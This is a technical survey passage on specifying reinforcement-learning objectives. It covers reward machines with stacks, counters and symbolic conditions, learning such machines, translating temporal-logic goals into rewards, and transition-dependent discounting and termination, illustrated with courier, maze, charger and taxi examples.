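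Their longer treatment, *Reward Machines* (2020; journal version 2022), separates the idea from Q-learning. After every action, the agent stores one synthetic experience per machine state, and any off-policy method (one that can learn from behavior other than its own current policy) can train on them. According to the review *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023), this method did better than the alternatives in most of the test environments. But the number of updates per step grows with the number of machine states, which matters for the larger machines below.

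### What a finite machine can and can't track

A general reward machine with a single state can express any Markov reward by outputting that reward function. With more states, it can express any reward that switches between finitely many Markov rewards according to rules a finite automaton can follow.

A set of event sequences is a regular language if some finite automaton can decide which sequences belong to it. A simple reward machine can express a reward on event sequences if and only if the reward takes finitely many values and, for each value, the sequences that end with that reward form a regular language. This covers loops, fixed orders of subtasks, and the earlier examples of the coffee request and the watchman's exclusive-or task.

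No finite machine can count without a limit. Suppose a courier logs pickups at a depot and deliveries at a customer's door, and the environment's state records only where the courier is. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 when the courier closes its shift, if it has logged exactly as many deliveries as pickups. The shift fails if the courier ever logs more deliveries than pickups.

If at most $n$ parcels may be outstanding at once, a machine with $n+2$ states is enough, with one state for each count from 0 to $n$ and one for a finished or failed shift. That is 5 states for $n=3$ and 102 for $n=100$. (An empty shift counts as balanced here, and excluding it takes one more state.)

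No single machine works for every $n$. Suppose one with $m$ states did. Among the $m+1$ sequences of 0 to $m$ pickups, two with different numbers of pickups, $i$ and $j$, must end in the same machine state. If $i$ deliveries follow and the shift then closes, the machine gives the same reward in both cases, but the reward should be 1 after $i$ pickups and 0 after $j$.

The limit matters less in short episodes. A shift of $T$ steps can contain at most $T/2$ matched pairs, so a finite machine is always enough for a given $T$. But the designer has to build a new machine whenever the shifts get longer, and the agent has to fill one more table for each extra state.

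### A stack, or several counters

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine a stack, a pile of symbols where it can read, remove or replace only the top one. For the courier, each pickup adds a token and each delivery removes one, and the shift is balanced when the stack is empty. Two machine states are now enough for every $n$. A stack can also track order. In the paper's main example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in, and on the way out the top symbol gives the move to undo next.

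These machines can express the deterministic context-free languages, which include most programming-language syntax. Their product with the environment is now infinite, and it is large even if the route is limited to ten moves, since four directions then give 1,398,101 possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues also consider policies that depend only on the top $k$ stack symbols. With $k=1$, the maze agent distinguishes five cases, and the courier sees whether anything is outstanding, which is all it needs to finish a shift correctly.

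They also give a test for whether the top $k$ symbols are enough. The designer solves the problem with the full stack, up to some maximum size, and checks that all situations that look alike to the restricted agent have the same value and the same optimal actions. Their maze fails this test under discounting, because two return trips of different lengths can pass through the same cell with the same top symbol. The restricted agent can still act optimally in the maze, because the proof only requires that situations that look alike share an optimal action, and in the maze they do.

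Counting reward automata, which Bester and others introduced in 2024, use counters instead of a stack. One counter is enough for the courier, but it is strictly weaker than a stack. Two counters are strictly stronger than one stack, because a machine with two can simulate any computer program. Such a machine can reward any condition on the history that a program can recognize. However, the simulation may need many internal steps between two events, and no general method can check whether they will end.

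The drawback for the learner is the number of counter values. Varricchione and colleagues prove a lower bound on this number with the task of repeating a sequence of zeros and ones backwards after a marker. After $n$ symbols there are $2^n$ possible sequences, and the counters must have a different setting for each, however many counters there are. A stack also has a different state for each sequence, but a policy can ignore all but the top symbol. A policy can't do this with counters, because the whole sequence is packed into a few numbers. For the courier, the number of possible stacks or counter values grows only in proportion to the length of the shift.

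The maze experiments show the difference. Varricchione and colleagues trained four agents on three mazes.

| Agent | 5×5 maze | 10×10 maze | 20×20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, sees only the top symbol | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Stack, sees all of it | Learned | Not learned | Not learned |
| Counters, ordinary Q-learning | Learned | Not learned | Not learned |
| Counters, replay for every machine state | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

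The counters failed partly because the automaton stored the route as a base-4 number and updated it by repeated addition. The number of operations per step therefore grew exponentially, and episodes also had a time limit. Replay made this worse by producing an imagined experience for every possible counter value. On a task that suits counters, which requires seeing one letter as many times as another, the replay agent with counters did about as well as the top-symbol agent, though its results varied more.

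In another experiment, agents trained on episodes with four deliveries and then had to make eight. Those using a hierarchical method, in which one policy chose the next destination and others navigated to it, learned to complete the longer task. A reward machine without a stack would have needed new states for the extra deliveries.

### Events that carry numbers

Reward machines with stacks or counters still read events from a fixed list. The Runtime Monitoring Language comes from software testing, where a monitor compares a running program's events with a specification. Its events can carry data, and its specifications can store that data in variables. One short rule can therefore express "move north by some distance $y$, then south by the same $y$", whereas an ordinary reward machine needs a state for each distance. Donnelly and colleagues use what remains of the specification as the machine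 state, much as Thiébaux and colleagues use future-looking formulas as memory.

Their machines can do everything an ordinary reward machine can, because the language includes all the operators of regular expressions. They can also handle the courier's unlimited count. The exact class of languages they cover is an open question. If the specification leaves infinitely many different remainders, the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning no longer applies.

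In the main experiment, the agent read a number $N$ from 1 to 10 at one letter, visited two others, and then had to visit a fourth $N$ times. It learned the task for all ten values. Counting automata learned it only up to 3, but this is weak evidence about counters because the experimenters had defined number events only up to 3. For those values, the counting automaton with replay was the fastest. Donnelly and colleagues concede that 3 was arbitrary but argue that any such list must stop at some number.

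They also argue that for the task "if you saw A fewer than $M$ times, go to C, otherwise go to D", the size of a counting automaton must grow with $M$, because the automaton can only test whether a counter is zero. This is wrong if a transition can add any constant, as in the automaton Varricchione and colleagues describe. At the first A, the automaton sets a counter to $M-1$. Each later A subtracts 1 until the counter reaches zero. The right choice is D if A has been seen and the counter is zero, and C otherwise. One counter and a few states are enough for every $M$.

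Donnelly and colleagues also give a bonus whenever the remaining specification changes, to reward progress. With an unlimited count, this can change the task, because every pickup changes what remains. A courier could earn bonuses forever by collecting parcels and never delivering any.

### Noisy rewards

Some extensions keep the memory finite but change the machine's inputs or outputs. A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards at each transition, and the agent receives a random draw from it. In the delivery task of Corazza and colleagues, for example, the price of ore varies, so two identical trips can earn different amounts.

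This adds nothing to the tasks a designer can express. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines whose outputs have the same averages lead to the same optimal policy, so an ordinary machine that pays the averages would do. The extension is useful when the agent doesn't know the machine and has to infer it. Their algorithm, a longer account of work they first published in 2022, builds on a method for rewards without noise:

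1. Start with a machine that has one state.
2. Train the agent with that machine and record the events and rewards of each episode.
3. If an episode contradicts the machine, find the smallest machine that fits every contradicting episode so far. A constraint solver tries one state, then two, and so on. Then return to step 2.

When rewards are noisy, the same events can produce different rewards, so no ordinary reward machine fits. Corazza and colleagues assume a known limit on the noise and accept a machine if every reward lies within that limit of the machine's average for that transition. They try adjusting the averages before searching for a new structure. The algorithm converges to a machine with the right averages if noise doesn't hide the difference between two outputs. It would fail, for example, if one transition gave rewards between 0 and 1 and another gave rewards between 0.1 and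 0.2. A single output centered on 0.5 fits both, although their averages would be 0.5 and 0.15 if the rewards were uniformly distributed.

In ten runs on the delivery task with noise, the new algorithm reached the best policy sooner than an approach that repeated each contradicting episode 20 times and averaged the rewards. The noise-free method inferred larger and larger machines until it timed out. Without noise, all three did equally well.

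### Conditions on the raw state

An ordinary reward machine needs a hand-written labeling function, which standard test environments don't include. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace events with formulas about the environment's state, such as "$x$ is at least 2 and below 3". They prove that Q-learning with replay still converges to an optimal policy when the state space is finite.

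Their main test is an office with 165 positions, where the agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching two rooms and then its starting point in sequence. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the average reward over 20 runs as a share of the maximum. The symbolic machine reached the maximum and exactly matched an ordinary machine with suitable labels, as expected, because the formulas here serve the same purpose as labels. Q-learning without a machine scored low. In a continuous version of the office, a neural network that received the last 100 states as input also scored low.

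Krug and Neider can also infer the machine, using the same loop, driven by episodes that contradict the current machine. The user supplies only the form of the formulas, for example an interval for each coordinate, and the solver finds the numbers. In the finite office, the learned machine gave the right reward on every possible run. In the continuous office, its intervals were slightly off (4.99995 instead of 5, for example), and the agent did well but not optimally. They attribute the shortfall to the neural networks, because agents given the correct machine also performed below the optimum.

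Reading states directly also limits what symbolic machines can express. Their formulas apply to the state the agent reaches, not to its action. The watchman's position is the same whether or not he checks a lock, so a symbolic machine can't express a reward of 1 per check unless the state also records his last action, although that reward is Markov. Each formula also gives a fixed reward, so on a continuous map no symbolic machine can express a reward that varies smoothly with distance to a goal.

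First-order reward machines, which Ardon and others published in 2025, keep the labeling function but allow conditions on whole sets of objects. For example, "every parcel is at the counter" is one formula however many parcels there are. Without this ability, a machine has to name each parcel, and the designer has to rewrite it when the number changes. Krug and Neider write that first-order machines often need fewer states and so learn faster, but that the published experiments use only small, discrete environments. They add that for a condition like "$x$ lies in this range", the designer has to fix the limits in advance.

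### Writing, learning or generating the machine

A designer who knows the task can write the machine by hand, as in the courier's case. If she can only recognize good behavior, or the reward comes from a source she can't inspect, the agent has to learn the machine. In the loop of contradicting episodes, the agent learns from whatever it happens to do. Rens and Raskin instead let it ask questions, using Dana Angluin's algorithm $L^*$. It can ask what rewards a given sequence of events produces, or whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the answer includes a sequence on which it fails. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the machine.

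The agent answers the first kind of question by making the events happen in its environment. This may take many attempts, and the agent must be able to start over. No one can answer the second kind exactly, so the agent looks for mistakes in its machine while it acts. Rens and Raskin tested this on a treasure hunt in which actions failed 5%, 15% or 25% of the time. The agent learned the correct machine in all ten trials at each setting, after about 240 to 340 attempts at questions and seven to eight minutes on average. With the machine, it earned a total reward between 495 and 1,459 over 2,000 actions, compared with about −1,800 for random actions. These totals exclude the actions it used to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra reward makes up for the actions needed to learn the machine.

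A learned reward machine can fail in situations that its training episodes didn't cover. One machine that Krug and Neider learned gives the final reward of 10 and stays in the same machine state. That is harmless in their office, because the episode ends there. If someone reused the machine in an office where the episode continued, the agent could collect 10 again at every step it spent at the last stop.

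A language model can also draft a reward machine from a plain-language description. The draft may not match the description, but it has finitely many states and transitions, so the designer can check them all before training and test the machine on event sequences whose rewards she knows.

### Choosing the events

However it is obtained, a reward machine can only distinguish histories that differ in their events. If the delivery task used the label "ore found" for both gold and platinum, no machine could give a higher reward for platinum. An agent trying to learn the machine would see the same events rewarded with 1 in one episode and 1.1 in another, and it might mistake the difference for noise. Krug and Neider point out that a simple machine cannot even express a Markov reward for reaching a particular position if no event marks that position.

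Very detailed events cause a different problem. Corazza and colleagues suggest that a user with no labels can treat every transition as its own event. This loses no information, but the machine must handle far more events, and the same sequence rarely occurs twice. They used such labels in a second test, about planting and selling crops. The approach that averages repeated episodes got stuck trying to collect five samples of one sequence, but their own algorithm still learned the best policy.

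The timing of events also matters. If "pickup" means being at the depot, a courier that waits there for three steps records three pickups. Varricchione and colleagues avoid this in their maze by triggering the treasure event only when the agent moves onto the treasure's cell. But their direction events record the action the agent chose, even if it didn't move. If an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, the machine still adds a move to the stack, and the agent later has to undo a move that didn't happen.

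## Goals about infinite runs in temporal logic

A reward machine gives its reward at a definite step, when some sequence of events is complete. Some goals have no such step, because no finite stretch of behavior proves that an agent has achieved them. For example, a designer may want a robot never to leave a safe region, or to keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs. Linear temporal logic, which is related to the logics for history-dependent rewards, can express both goals in a few symbols. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for verifying computer programs.

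A formula combines basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "safe" or "charger", using "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators. "Next $f$" means that $f$ holds one step later. "Always $f$" means that $f$ holds from now on, and "eventually $f$" means that $f$ holds now or at some later step. "$f$ until $g$" means that $g$ holds at some point and $f$ holds at every step before then.

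The first goal is "always safe". The second is "always eventually charger", which means that at every step another visit is still to come, so the robot visits the charger infinitely often. Reversing the order gives "eventually always safe", which allows the robot to leave the safe region finitely many times. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three classic control exercises this way: a pole on a cart should always stay up, a car should eventually reach the top of a hill, and a pendulum should eventually always stay up.

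The logic of Brafman and colleagues applies to finite runs. Here a run is infinite, and the formula is true or false of the whole run. The value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

### A probability that jumps

Suppose a robot starts in the safe region and its policy exits with probability $d$ at each step. It stays inside for $t$ steps with probability $(1-d)^t$, which shrinks to 0 as $t$ grows for any positive $d$. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore 1 if $d = 0$ and 0 otherwise. If the robot can't return, a reward of 1 per safe step, discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$, gives the policy a value of $1/(1 - 0.99(1-d))$, which changes continuously with $d$.

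| Probability $d$ of leaving per step | Probability of staying safe forever | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50.3 |

No other reward can reproduce the middle column. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that Markov rewards and reward machines cannot express some policy orderings that temporal logic can. The reason is that discounted values are continuous in the policy, so a small change in the policy changes the value only a little. Rewards in the distant future add almost nothing (at $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after step 2,000 adds less than a millionth of the largest reward), and the probabilities of earlier events change smoothly with the policy.

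The formula ranks all policies with $d > 0$ equally. A continuous value that is constant for all positive $d$ must have the same value at $d = 0$, so the policy that never leaves would tie with the rest. The charger goal has the opposite jump. If the robot goes to the charger with probability $x$ at each step, it satisfies the formula with probability 1 for every $x > 0$ and with probability 0 at $x = 0$.

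This failure is less serious than it looks. The reward in the table still makes never leaving the only optimal policy, and it arguably ranks the other policies better than the formula does. A robot with $d$ equal to one in a trillion has about a one-in-a-million chance of leaving during its first million steps, yet the formula ranks it equal to a robot that leaves immediately. Designers can therefore settle for a reward whose optimal policies all maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

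### From a formula to a reward

The usual translation has three steps:

1. Turn the formula into a Büchi automaton, which is a finite automaton with some transitions marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment, as with a reward machine.
3. Give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and use a discount factor close to 1.

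For "always eventually charger", the automaton needs one state, and its transitions are accepting when the robot is at the charger. For "always safe", it needs two states, "safe so far" and a trap. "Eventually always safe" is harder, because the steps so far don't show whether the final safe stretch has begun. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use automata that can guess when it has begun. In the combined process, the agent can make this guess by taking an extra action, and any unsafe step after that leads to the trap.

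The third step can go wrong because the reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, while the formula depends only on whether they go on forever. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that always takes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 1/2 chance of taking them at every step and a 1/2 chance of never taking any. The first is certain to satisfy the formula, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it earns about 10 while the second earns 50 in expectation. Raising the discount factor doesn't change the ranking, since the average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5.

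They also found a flaw in an earlier method by Sadigh and others, which uses a different kind of automaton and a separate reward for each way of satisfying the formula. In their example, a robot on a two-by-two grid should settle in either of the two cells next to its start and never enter the opposite corner. At each step, it can rest or move to a random neighboring cell. It always succeeds if it moves once and then rests. But if the reward is for only one of the two good cells, a robot that lands in the other keeps moving and risks entering the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, it succeeds 2/3 of the time.

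### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues avoid both problems by adding a final state to the environment. Every accepting transition leads there with probability $1-\zeta$, where $0 < \zeta < 1$. The agent maximizes the probability of ever reaching this state. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, even if those transitions are rare. This has the same effect as discounting by $\zeta$ at accepting transitions and not discounting at other steps.

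Their main theorem says that for every environment there is a threshold such that, for any $\zeta$ above it, every policy that is best at reaching the final state also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Let $a$ be the probability that a policy produces an accepting run and $p$ the probability that it reaches the final state. Then

$$a \;\le\; p \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f$$

where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. The error comes only from these early transitions, which can send the agent to the final state although the run would later have stopped accepting. It is enough to consider the finitely many deterministic stationary policies of the combined process, so there is a smallest gap between the best $a$ and the next best. Once $(1-\zeta)f$ is below that gap for all of them, no inferior policy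 can come out on top.

If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any $\zeta$ works in theory, because only such policies reach the final state with certainty. In practice, a low $\zeta$ can still mislead a learner. After 20 early accepting transitions, an agent with $\zeta = 0.5$ has reached the final state with probability 0.999999, even if its run later violates the formula, and Q-learning can't reliably distinguish that probability from 1. In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, Q-learning treated a chain of states like this as equal to one that satisfies the formula until $\zeta$ was close to 1. With $\zeta = 0.9999$, however, an agent needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average to reach the final state once.

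A model checker with full access to the environments confirmed that the method found the right satisfaction probabilities on 21 test problems, the largest of which had 122 states.

### No fixed discount is safe

The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. Suppose a robot chooses once between two chargers, and its goal is "always eventually charger". The first charger is on a ledge, where the robot can charge at every step but falls off for good with probability $d$ per step. The second is behind a door that is open with probability $1/2$. If the door is open, the robot can charge forever. Otherwise, it never charges.

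The door succeeds with probability 1/2. The ledge succeeds with probability 1 if $d = 0$ and with probability 0 otherwise. With $d = 0.001$ and $\zeta = 0.99$, the robot on the ledge reaches the added final state with probability 0.91, so a robot trained this way chooses the ledge and is certain to fall eventually. It chooses the door only if $\zeta$ is above $1/(1+d)$, about 0.999 here. The same threshold applies to an ordinary discount factor with a reward of 1 per step of charging. If $d$ is one in a million, the threshold rises to 0.999999.

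Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, study how to translate a temporal-logic formula into another objective using the states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities. Such a translation preserves optimality if, whatever the probabilities are, every optimal policy for the new objective is also optimal for the formula. They prove that no optimality-preserving translation turns every temporal-logic formula into a reward machine with discounted rewards.

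The two chargers show why. If $d = 0$, the ledge is strictly better, so the reward machine must give it a strictly higher value than the door. The reward doesn't depend on $d$, and the ledge's value is continuous in $d$ for the same reason that it is continuous in the policy. The ledge therefore still has the higher value for some small positive $d$, although the robot is then certain to fall.

This proof assumes that the designer does not change the environment. Alur and colleagues also study translations that do change it, for example by adding the final state, provided that an agent can still simulate the new environment without knowing the probabilities. They call a translation robust if policies that are nearly optimal for the rewards are also nearly optimal for the formula. This matters because a learner with limited data usually finds only a nearly optimal policy. They show that no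 such translation into discounted rewards is robust, even for formulas as simple as "always safe" or "eventually goal". In the first example, a robot with $d$ equal to one in a million has a discounted value of 99.99 out of 100, but its probability of staying safe forever is 0.

### Which formulas an agent can learn

The difficulty remains even when the goal is not translated into a reward. Yang and colleagues study whether any algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy with high probability when the number of samples may grow only polynomially with the size of the environment, the required accuracy and the required confidence. They prove that this is possible for a temporal-logic formula in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that its truth can always be determined after some fixed number of steps. "Safe for the next two steps" is finitary, while "always safe"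 and "eventually goal" are not.

Their proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. In the first environment, action $a_1$ leads to the goal with probability $p$ and action $a_2$ leads to a dead end with probability $p$. In the second, the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Always taking the right action reaches the goal with certainty, but until the agent has seen itself leave the waiting state, it can only guess which action that is. To be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, it needs at least

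$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,600 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. No limit that ignores $p$ is enough.

The same pair of environments works for every other non-finitary formula. For each such formula, some pattern makes it true (or false) if repeated forever, but after any number of repetitions a different continuation can still make it false (or true). Yang and colleagues label the states with these patterns so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal. Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower version of this result for safety and reachability formulas.

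This result does not apply to discounted rewards because they make rare events unimportant. With a reward of 1 per step at the goal, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, choosing the wrong action lowers the return by only about 0.01 out of a possible 100, so an agent that guesses wrong is still nearly optimal. Under the formula, an agent that makes the same mistake loses the whole value.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so an algorithm may still do well in most of them. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on these environments with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned, but they needed many more samples as $p$ fell, and in an unknown environment no one can say in advance how many are enough.

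### Changing the goal or restricting the environment

Knowing more about the environment can help. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and others that has a guarantee if the designer supplies the smallest transition probability. In the charger problem, if the designer knows that $d$ is either 0 or at least 0.001, any discount factor above 0.9991 leads to the right choice.

Another reply is to change the meaning of the formula. In geometric temporal logic, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, each temporal operator has a random time limit, so "always safe" means "safe until the limit runs out". If the limit runs out with probability 0.01 per step, the robot that leaves with probability 0.001 per step succeeds with probability 0.91 instead of 0. This removes the jump, but the robot with two chargers would again choose the ledge. A designer may well agree with that choice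 if the robot will run for a few hundred steps, but would need a longer limit if it is meant to run for years. Yang and colleagues conjecture that objectives with a fixed parameter such as $\zeta$ are learnable in their sense, but leave open whether other logics of this kind are.

A third reply is to replace the discounted sum with the limit-average reward, the long-run average per step:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

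With a reward of 1 per step of charging, the ledge has an average reward of 1 if $d = 0$ and 0 otherwise, and the door has an average reward of 1/2. This ranking matches the formula's for every $d$. Subramani and colleagues note that limit-average values can jump in the way that temporal logic requires.

The limit average still favors frequent accepting transitions over guaranteed ones, as in the comparison between 0.1 and 0.5. It also ignores any finite beginning of a run, so a robot that leaves the safe region once and returns scores as well as one that never leaves. Adding the automaton's state fixes the second problem, because the automaton stays in the trap after the first exit.

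Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, solve the first problem by restricting both the goals and the environments. The goals must be absolute liveness properties, which means that adding any finite beginning to a successful run leaves it successful. "Always eventually charger" qualifies and "always safe" does not, though its weaker form "eventually always safe" does. The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. (They extend the result to environments that also have states the agent eventually leaves for good.)

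Under these conditions, the agent never has to choose between frequent success and certain success. The best average reward is the same from every state, so if the goal is achievable, a policy that earns this average from every state can't get stuck in states where accepting transitions stop. A communicating environment may stop being communicating when combined with the automaton, so Kazemi and colleagues design their reward machine to preserve the property. The agent then learns with a form of Q-learning that estimates the average reward and subtracts it from each reward, so it needs no discount or restarts.

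These conditions exclude the ledge, because the robot can't return after a fall. They also make discounting less of a problem in principle. If the combined process is communicating and only accepting transitions earn a reward, any positive discount factor gives every state a positive optimal value, so an optimal policy again can't settle where accepting transitions stop. The advantage of averages is mostly practical. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward from a charger 2,000 steps away is discounted to about two billionths of its size, which a learner can hardly distinguish from zero. Kazemi and colleagues report that their method reliably found optimal policies in tests without restarts, including cases where earlier methods failed.

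They also let the designer add a second objective, an ordinary average reward that the agent maximizes among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. This combination can require unlimited memory. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step of work and must also visit its charger infinitely often. Visiting at any fixed rate, however low, keeps its average reward below 1, and never visiting violates the formula. The robot can reach an average of 1 only by making its visits rarer and rarer, for example at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

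### What temporal logic can't express

Temporal logic easily expresses the watchman's exclusive-or task if one of the basic statements records whether he is checking a lock. The formula requires him always to do the opposite of what he did one step earlier. The policies $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ satisfy it with probability 1, while $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{22}$ and the coin-tossing watchman satisfy it with probability 0. Formulas can pick out all 15 non-empty sets of his deterministic policies, while a Markov reward under the equal criterion can pick out 9.

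But no formula can produce any of the 24 strict rankings of those four policies, while a Markov reward can produce 8 of them. A formula is either true or false of a run. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, so the policy's value is 0 or 1, and at least two of any three policies must tie. Subramani and colleagues use this argument to show that temporal logic can't express some orderings that Markov rewards and limit-average rewards can.

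A formula such as "eventually goal" can't express a preference for speed, because it only divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A robot certain to arrive after ten steps has the same value as one certain to arrive after ten thousand. The designer can add a deadline, such as "goal within 20 steps", but this only moves the boundary between the two groups. In random environments, policies can have values between 0 and 1, but these values measure how likely success is, not how good it is.

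## Discounting and termination as part of the task

A discounted reward expresses the preference for speed that a formula such as "eventually goal" leaves out. A robot that receives 1 on arrival gets $\gamma^{10}$ if it arrives after ten steps and $\gamma^{20}$ if it takes twenty. How much speed matters depends on the discount factor. As the watchman's two doors showed, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 can reverse the order of two policies. It can also change which policy is best.

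Suppose a courier can deliver a small parcel at once for a reward of 3, or fetch a large parcel and deliver it two steps later for a reward of 8. At the start, the large parcel is worth $8\gamma^2$. This is 2 when $\gamma = 0.5$, so the courier should deliver the small parcel, and 6.48 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the courier should deliver the large one. The better choice changes at $\gamma \approx 0.61$.

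A designer who can choose the discount, which Abel and colleagues hold fixed, can express more tasks, though not the exclusive-or task.

### The discount as a chance that the task ends

Suppose every reward counts in full, but after each step the task ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. The agent reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$ and earns nothing after the end. Its expected total reward is therefore

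$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[R(s_t,a_t)]$$

which is the ordinary discounted value. A courier with $\gamma = 0.5$ should act like one whose job has an even chance of ending after each step.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses this equivalence between discounting and termination to leave the discount out of its definition of a Markov decision process. If a transition already ends the task with probability $q$, a discount of $\gamma$ raises that probability to $1-\gamma(1-q)$. With $q = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it becomes 0.145.

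Discounting and random termination are equivalent only for expected totals. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.5$, the discounted return is always 2. If rewards are undiscounted and the episode instead ends with probability 0.5 after each step, the total is 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time and so on, with an average of 2. Under a square-root utility, the expected utility is about 1.41 for the discounted return and 1.35 for the random total.

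Real tasks rarely have the same chance of ending at every step. A taxi ride ends when the passenger gets out. The final state that Hahn and colleagues add for temporal logic can be reached only from accepting transitions. If the chance of ending can depend on what happens, the discount can too.

### One discount per transition

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the constant with a function $\gamma(s,a,s')$ between 0 and 1, the transition-dependent discount. If $\gamma_t$ is the discount of the transition at step $t$, the return is

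$$G = r_0 + \gamma_0 r_1 + \gamma_0\gamma_1 r_2 + \gamma_0\gamma_1\gamma_2 r_3 + \dots$$

Equal discounts give the usual return. A single discount of 0 cuts off everything after it.

This lets one definition cover two kinds of task that usually need separate treatment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a task episodic if it ends when the agent enters an absorbing state, which leads only to itself with a reward of 0, and continuing if it can go on forever. The absorbing state keeps the sum of rewards correct, but the agent can't leave it, so programmers have to move the agent back to the start manually for each new episode.

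White's example is a chain of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, with a reward of −1 per step. The agent starts in $s_1$ and finishes by moving right from $s_3$. White lets that last move lead back to $s_1$ with a discount of 0 and gives every other move a discount of 1. Always moving right is then worth −3 from $s_1$, the correct total for three steps, and the agent starts its next episode without any extra state.

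The discount has to depend on the transition, not only on the state. Suppose every transition into $s_1$ has a discount of 0. Then going back from $s_2$ to $s_1$ also counts as finishing the task, with a return of −1. Going on through $s_3$ gives a return of −2, so the agent turns back.

*AdaGamma* (2026) uses state-dependent discounts for temporal adaptation. A discount that helps an agent learn may differ from the one that defines its task. As the courier's choice shows, changing the discount can change how policies rank, so the designer still has to judge the learned policy by the task's own discount.

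### Ending the task in the wrong place

White shows how much the placement matters using a taxi that must pick up a passenger and drop him at a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning adds a small penalty, which doubles when the passenger is aboard. White treats the pickup as the end of a subtask and tries three ways of discounting it.

- **A discount of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere** gives the best route, with a total reward of −7.7. The taxi approaches the passenger in a direction that saves turns afterwards.
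- **A discount of 0 on the pickup** gives −8. The taxi saves turns on the way to the passenger and ignores which way it will face when it leaves.
- **A discount of 0 on the state "at the pickup point with the passenger inside"** means that he never arrives. Each time the taxi drives away, it does better to turn back and cut off its future costs again than to pay for the whole trip.

In theory, a constant discount close to 1 should also produce the best route. But in White's experiment, numerical imprecision led to a worse one, because the differences between routes were tiny compared with the long sum of step penalties.

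Ending a task also has a value of exactly 0, so an agent prefers to end it whenever continuing is worth less. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discount, and stepping into a fire gives −10 and ends the task. An agent next to the fire and more than ten steps from the goal then does best to step into the fire. Adding 2 to every reward does not fix this, because each ordinary step then gives +1 and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of policies when they end at different times. It never did so in the alternating environment with a constant discount, because every policy had the same total discount weight.

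Time limits cause a less obvious version of this error. Programmers often stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps to restart the agent. If the task has a real deadline, the episode really ends there, and the state should include the time left. If the limit is only a convenience, the last transition should keep its ordinary discount, and the learner should add its estimate of the reward the agent would have received from there.

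At $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever has a value of 100. If the learner treats a time-limit cutoff as termination, the same state has a value of only 9.6 ten steps before the cutoff. An agent that can't observe the time remaining learns some average of such values, and it undervalues anything whose reward comes late.

### Preferences that need a varying discount

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a set of preferences that no constant discount fits. In the example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths at different levels. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb back up.

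| Behavior | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Start on the middle path and jump at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and jump after one step | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump at both of the first two steps | 70 |
| Start on the high path, take one step, then jump twice | 60 |

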